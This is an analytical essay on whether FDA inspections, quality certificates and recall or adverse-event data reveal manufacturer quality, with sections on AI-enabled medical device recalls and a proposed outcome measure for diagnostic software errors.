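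Ball also told the committee that generic drugs made in India had over 50% more serious adverse events than American equivalents with the same active ingredient, dosage form and route of administration. The gap was mainly in older, cheaper drugs. This supports the case for regulators looking at makers as well as products, since products with equivalent designs can turn out differently. The argument is weaker for software because every copy of a version is identical.

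An unfavorable result might also do harm, for example by interrupting supply. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that drug shortages were more common after unfavorable inspections. Wang, Anand, Ball and a colleague disputed this finding using 20 years of FDA inspection data, the University of Illinois business school reported in Gies Business' *Study* (2025).

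The researchers objected that badly run plants both fail inspections and run out of drugs, so a simple comparison wrongly attributes the effects of bad management to the inspection. They used instrumental variables, a method that relies on a factor that affects the verdict but has no other connection with shortages. With that method, plants told to make voluntary improvements were 77.2% less likely to have a shortage in the next 12 months, and plants with the worst verdict were 96.4% less likely.

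The proposed explanation is that plants fix their processes after a bad inspection and then produce more reliably. If this is right, it is rare evidence that inspections improve companies rather than merely identify the better ones. However, the effects are suspiciously large, and they depend on the instrumental variable having no other link to shortages. The study also measured supply, so it does not show that patients received safer drugs.

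A study led by Emily Cuddy of Duke University suggests that long gaps between inspections matter too. According to RAPS, it covered FDA's inspections of foreign drug plants from 2012 to 2022 and found lower compliance when more time had passed since the last inspection. FDA may have returned first to the plants it worried about, which would produce the same pattern.

### Device inspections and later recalls

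The main study of device plants is Ball, Siemsen and Shah's *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017). They linked 4,767 FDA inspections over seven years to 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). They estimated each plant's recall hazard, the rate at which recalls occur.

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* found that inspection verdicts reliably predicted later recalls when the investigator was visiting the plant for the first time, but became unreliable as the same investigator returned. Whatever the verdict, the recall hazard was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. The third-visit figure comes from a small group, as the paper's appendix counts only 171 third visits, compared with 3,197 first visits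 and 1,285 second visits.

Siemsen suggested that plant managers may relax once they know the investigator. He and his colleagues estimated that sending a different investigator each time would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, and add $800,000 in travel costs, about $8,000 per recall prevented.

The estimate assumes that familiarity causes the extra recalls. But FDA did not assign investigators at random, and it may have sent them back to plants already in trouble. An investigator who knows a plant well might also find more faults and so prompt more recalls, which can be good for patients, as at iRhythm. Complacency seems more likely than better detection because the recall hazard rose regardless of the inspection's outcome, but the data are insufficient to establish the cause.

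If bad verdicts predict recalls, investigators can recognize a weak plant, which is useful to know and not obvious. This main finding does not show whether the inspection then made the plant better. Testing that would require comparable plants that FDA did not inspect.

These inspections also took place under the old regulation. FDA had carried out just over 100 inspections under the new one by early May, according to RAPS (2026). Investigators now choose records by risk instead of by statistical sample, which could make their verdicts more informative or just more variable. It will take years of recall data to find out which.

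### Certificates and ISO 9001

ISO 13485 grew out of ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management systems. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in all.

Companies that adopted the ISO 9001 quality management standard were far less likely to go out of business than those that did not. In the working-paper version of *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel add that, among surviving companies, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment, payroll and average earnings. Injury rates among adopters' workers fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

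Matching removes differences that researchers can measure, such as size or industry, but not differences in management. Companies whose managers were organized enough to pass a certification audit were probably more likely to survive anyway. The study also had no data on whether customers got better products, only on how companies and their employees fared.

The study does not identify an effect of ISO 13485 on medical devices, and such an effect would be hard to identify. Most developers that export already need an audited quality system, so the uncertified ones are mainly small or new companies that sell in one country, and they differ from the rest in many other ways. The best opportunity to measure the effect may come when rules change. When Canada made MDSAP certificates compulsory, for example, researchers could have compared companies that already met the standard with those that had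 to catch up. The American switch to ISO 13485 in February allows a similar comparison, because exporters had long followed the standard and many domestic companies had not.

### FDA's Case for Quality

FDA has also used an initiative called Case for Quality to encourage companies to do more than the rules require. In 2018 it launched a pilot of voluntary "quality maturity appraisals". Certified outside assessors judge a company's quality system on continuous improvement and organizational excellence, according to *Foreign FDA Inspections of Medical Device Manufacturers increase by 243%*.

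In a report that year, FDA linked its ordinary inspections to several improvements, according to Healthcare Packaging. Most companies had corrected their violations when FDA inspected them again. FDA had also focused on finding companies that failed to report problems, and voluntary recalls and adverse event reports had increased.

These are FDA's measurements of its own work. The appraisals are also hard to evaluate because companies volunteer for them. A company with a chaotic complaints department has little reason to invite outside assessors, so the volunteers probably already had better systems than average. Even if they later had fewer problems than other companies, the appraisals might have contributed nothing.

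In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to join the new system than it could use, so the researchers allocated the work by lot. FDA could do the same if more device companies volunteered than the assessors could handle. It could draw lots to decide who went first and compare the early group with the companies still waiting. The comparison would be fair because all the companies would be volunteers.

### Recalls of AI devices

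*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) searched FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices that the agency had cleared and found recalls for 60 of them (6.3%). These devices had 182 recall events, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

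Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose public FDA summary reported no clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6), which made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. A spokesperson for the federal health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

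In June 2026, Ren, Zheng and colleagues found a weaker link in a largely overlapping set of devices (*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*).

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Outcome | Any recall | Time until recall |
| Comparison | No reported validation, against some | No information on a clinical study, against a reported study |
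| Result | 2.8 times the odds | 1.39 times the hazard |
| 95% interval | 1.6 to 4.7 | 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no effect |

In Ren and colleagues' unadjusted data, recalls affected 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. Their model reduced this gap, partly because it adjusted for problems that users and companies reported after sale. But if weak testing leads to these problems and the problems lead to recalls, adjusting for them removes some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. The true association may therefore lie between the unadjusted and adjusted results.

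Hardware made a bigger difference. Devices that combined software with equipment had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. Some of the recalls that Lee and colleagues counted were for physical or biochemical hazards, which an AI model does not usually cause, so an "AI device" may be recalled for a hardware fault such as a bad cable.

Both studies give some support to stricter product review. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests or making clearances expire unless the company supplies more data. Neither study shows that more testing would have prevented the recalls, because a company that skips clinical tests may be careless in other ways too.

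The two studies reveal much less about developers. Neither team had data on inspections, certificates or audit grades, so neither could test whether companies with better quality systems had fewer recalls. The only strong result about companies is that publicly traded ones had more recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press companies to launch too early. But public companies are also larger, so they probably have more devices in use and more staff to investigate complaints, and either would produce more recalls.

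Ren and colleagues found that 12 of the 31 devices with reports of use problems were recalled. A use problem means that people used the device in a way the company had not expected. This finding bears on quality systems because design control covers instructions, training and tests with real users, so an investigator could examine how a company had handled them.

The obvious next study would link inspection verdicts on AI developers to later recalls, as Ball, Siemsen and Shah did for device plants. With 60 devices recalled in all, and inspections of class II developers often years apart, there may be too few cases to detect anything but a very large effect.

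### Adverse event reports

Recalls are a company's response to a problem. Adverse event reports should show the problems themselves. For AI devices they show very little.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) links 823 cleared AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, and most concerned two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* similarly found 489 reports for 36 devices, about 5% of the devices it covers.

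Some of the other 95% of devices must also have had faults. Babic and colleagues warn against ranking products by number of reports, because nobody knows how often hospitals use each one and the companies with the most reports may be the most diligent about reporting.

The existing reports are often incomplete. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. Two reports recorded a death, but according to both, the device was not responsible.

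The reporting categories also suit AI badly. Companies must classify each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. A program that FDA cleared with a sensitivity of 93% for collapsed lungs will miss about seven in every hundred even when it works as designed. If its sensitivity drops to 80% at a hospital with new X-ray machines, the extra misses look like the expected ones, so nobody has an obvious malfunction to report.

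### Why the better developer can have more recalls

Suppose two developers each ship ten defects and issue a recall for every defect they find. Developer A investigates few complaints and detects three. Developer B tracks every version, follows up every complaint and detects nine.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Defects shipped | 10 | 10 |
| Share detected | 30% | 90% |
| Recalls | 3 | 9 |
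| Defects still in use | 7 | 1 |

B would look three times as bad as A in a comparison of recall counts, even though hospitals using A's software have seven times as many undiscovered defects. A good quality system should also prevent some defects, but B could still have more recalls than A. If B shipped only five defects, half as many as A, it would still expect four or five recalls. It would have to ship only about three to match A's count.

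The effect has appeared in practice, since FDA reported that voluntary recalls increased after its investigators began looking for unreported problems. Companies also have considerable freedom over recalls. An FDA official told a conference that the agency rarely uses its authority to order one, RAPS reported. According to GAO, the agency also cannot force a company to follow its advice on how to carry out certain recalls.

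Ball seems to have become more cautious about using recalls as a measure. In 2017 he told Today's Medical Developments that they were more objective than violations because they are "hard to manipulate". In his 2025 testimony he preferred adverse events for judging generic drugs, because people outside the company initiate the reports, while companies have some discretion over recalls. This seems right for drugs, but people outside the company may never notice an error in diagnostic software.

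Software gives companies even more discretion over what to call a recall. Lee and colleagues could not count updates that the company did not label as recalls. If the X-ray company finds that version 1.0 misses small collapses and fixes this in version 1.1, the fix may appear in the data as a recall or not at all. Changes made under an authorized plan are just as hard to see, because studies of those plans do not cover what happens after authorization.

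### What a good outcome measure would be

A better measure would be the number of harmful errors that reach patients, including unreported ones, divided by the number of patients who needed a correct answer. Dividing this way keeps a widely used product from looking worse just because it has more users. Someone other than the developer would collect the data, using the same definition for every company, and would record which software version was in use.

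For the X-ray program, the measure could be the number of collapsed lungs it misses per 100 patients who have one. Hospitals could count the misses using radiologists' final reports, as a teaching hospital could for its own model. Radiologists may read an unflagged image less carefully, so independent readers should also check a random sample.

The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose one company's program misses 7% of collapsed lungs and another's misses 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about 1,350 patients with a collapsed lung for each program. If 2% of X-rays show a collapse, that means roughly 68,000 X-rays per program. A group of hospitals could collect that many, but a single hospital might need several years.

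With such a measure, regulators could also test their own oversight. FDA cannot visit every developer of class II software soon, so some have to wait. Among companies with similar risks, it could choose at random which to inspect first, then compare the change in error rates at the inspected companies with the change at those still waiting. Comparing changes rather than the error rates themselves would matter because a program that finds collapsed lungs and one that measures bone density have very different error rates to begin with.
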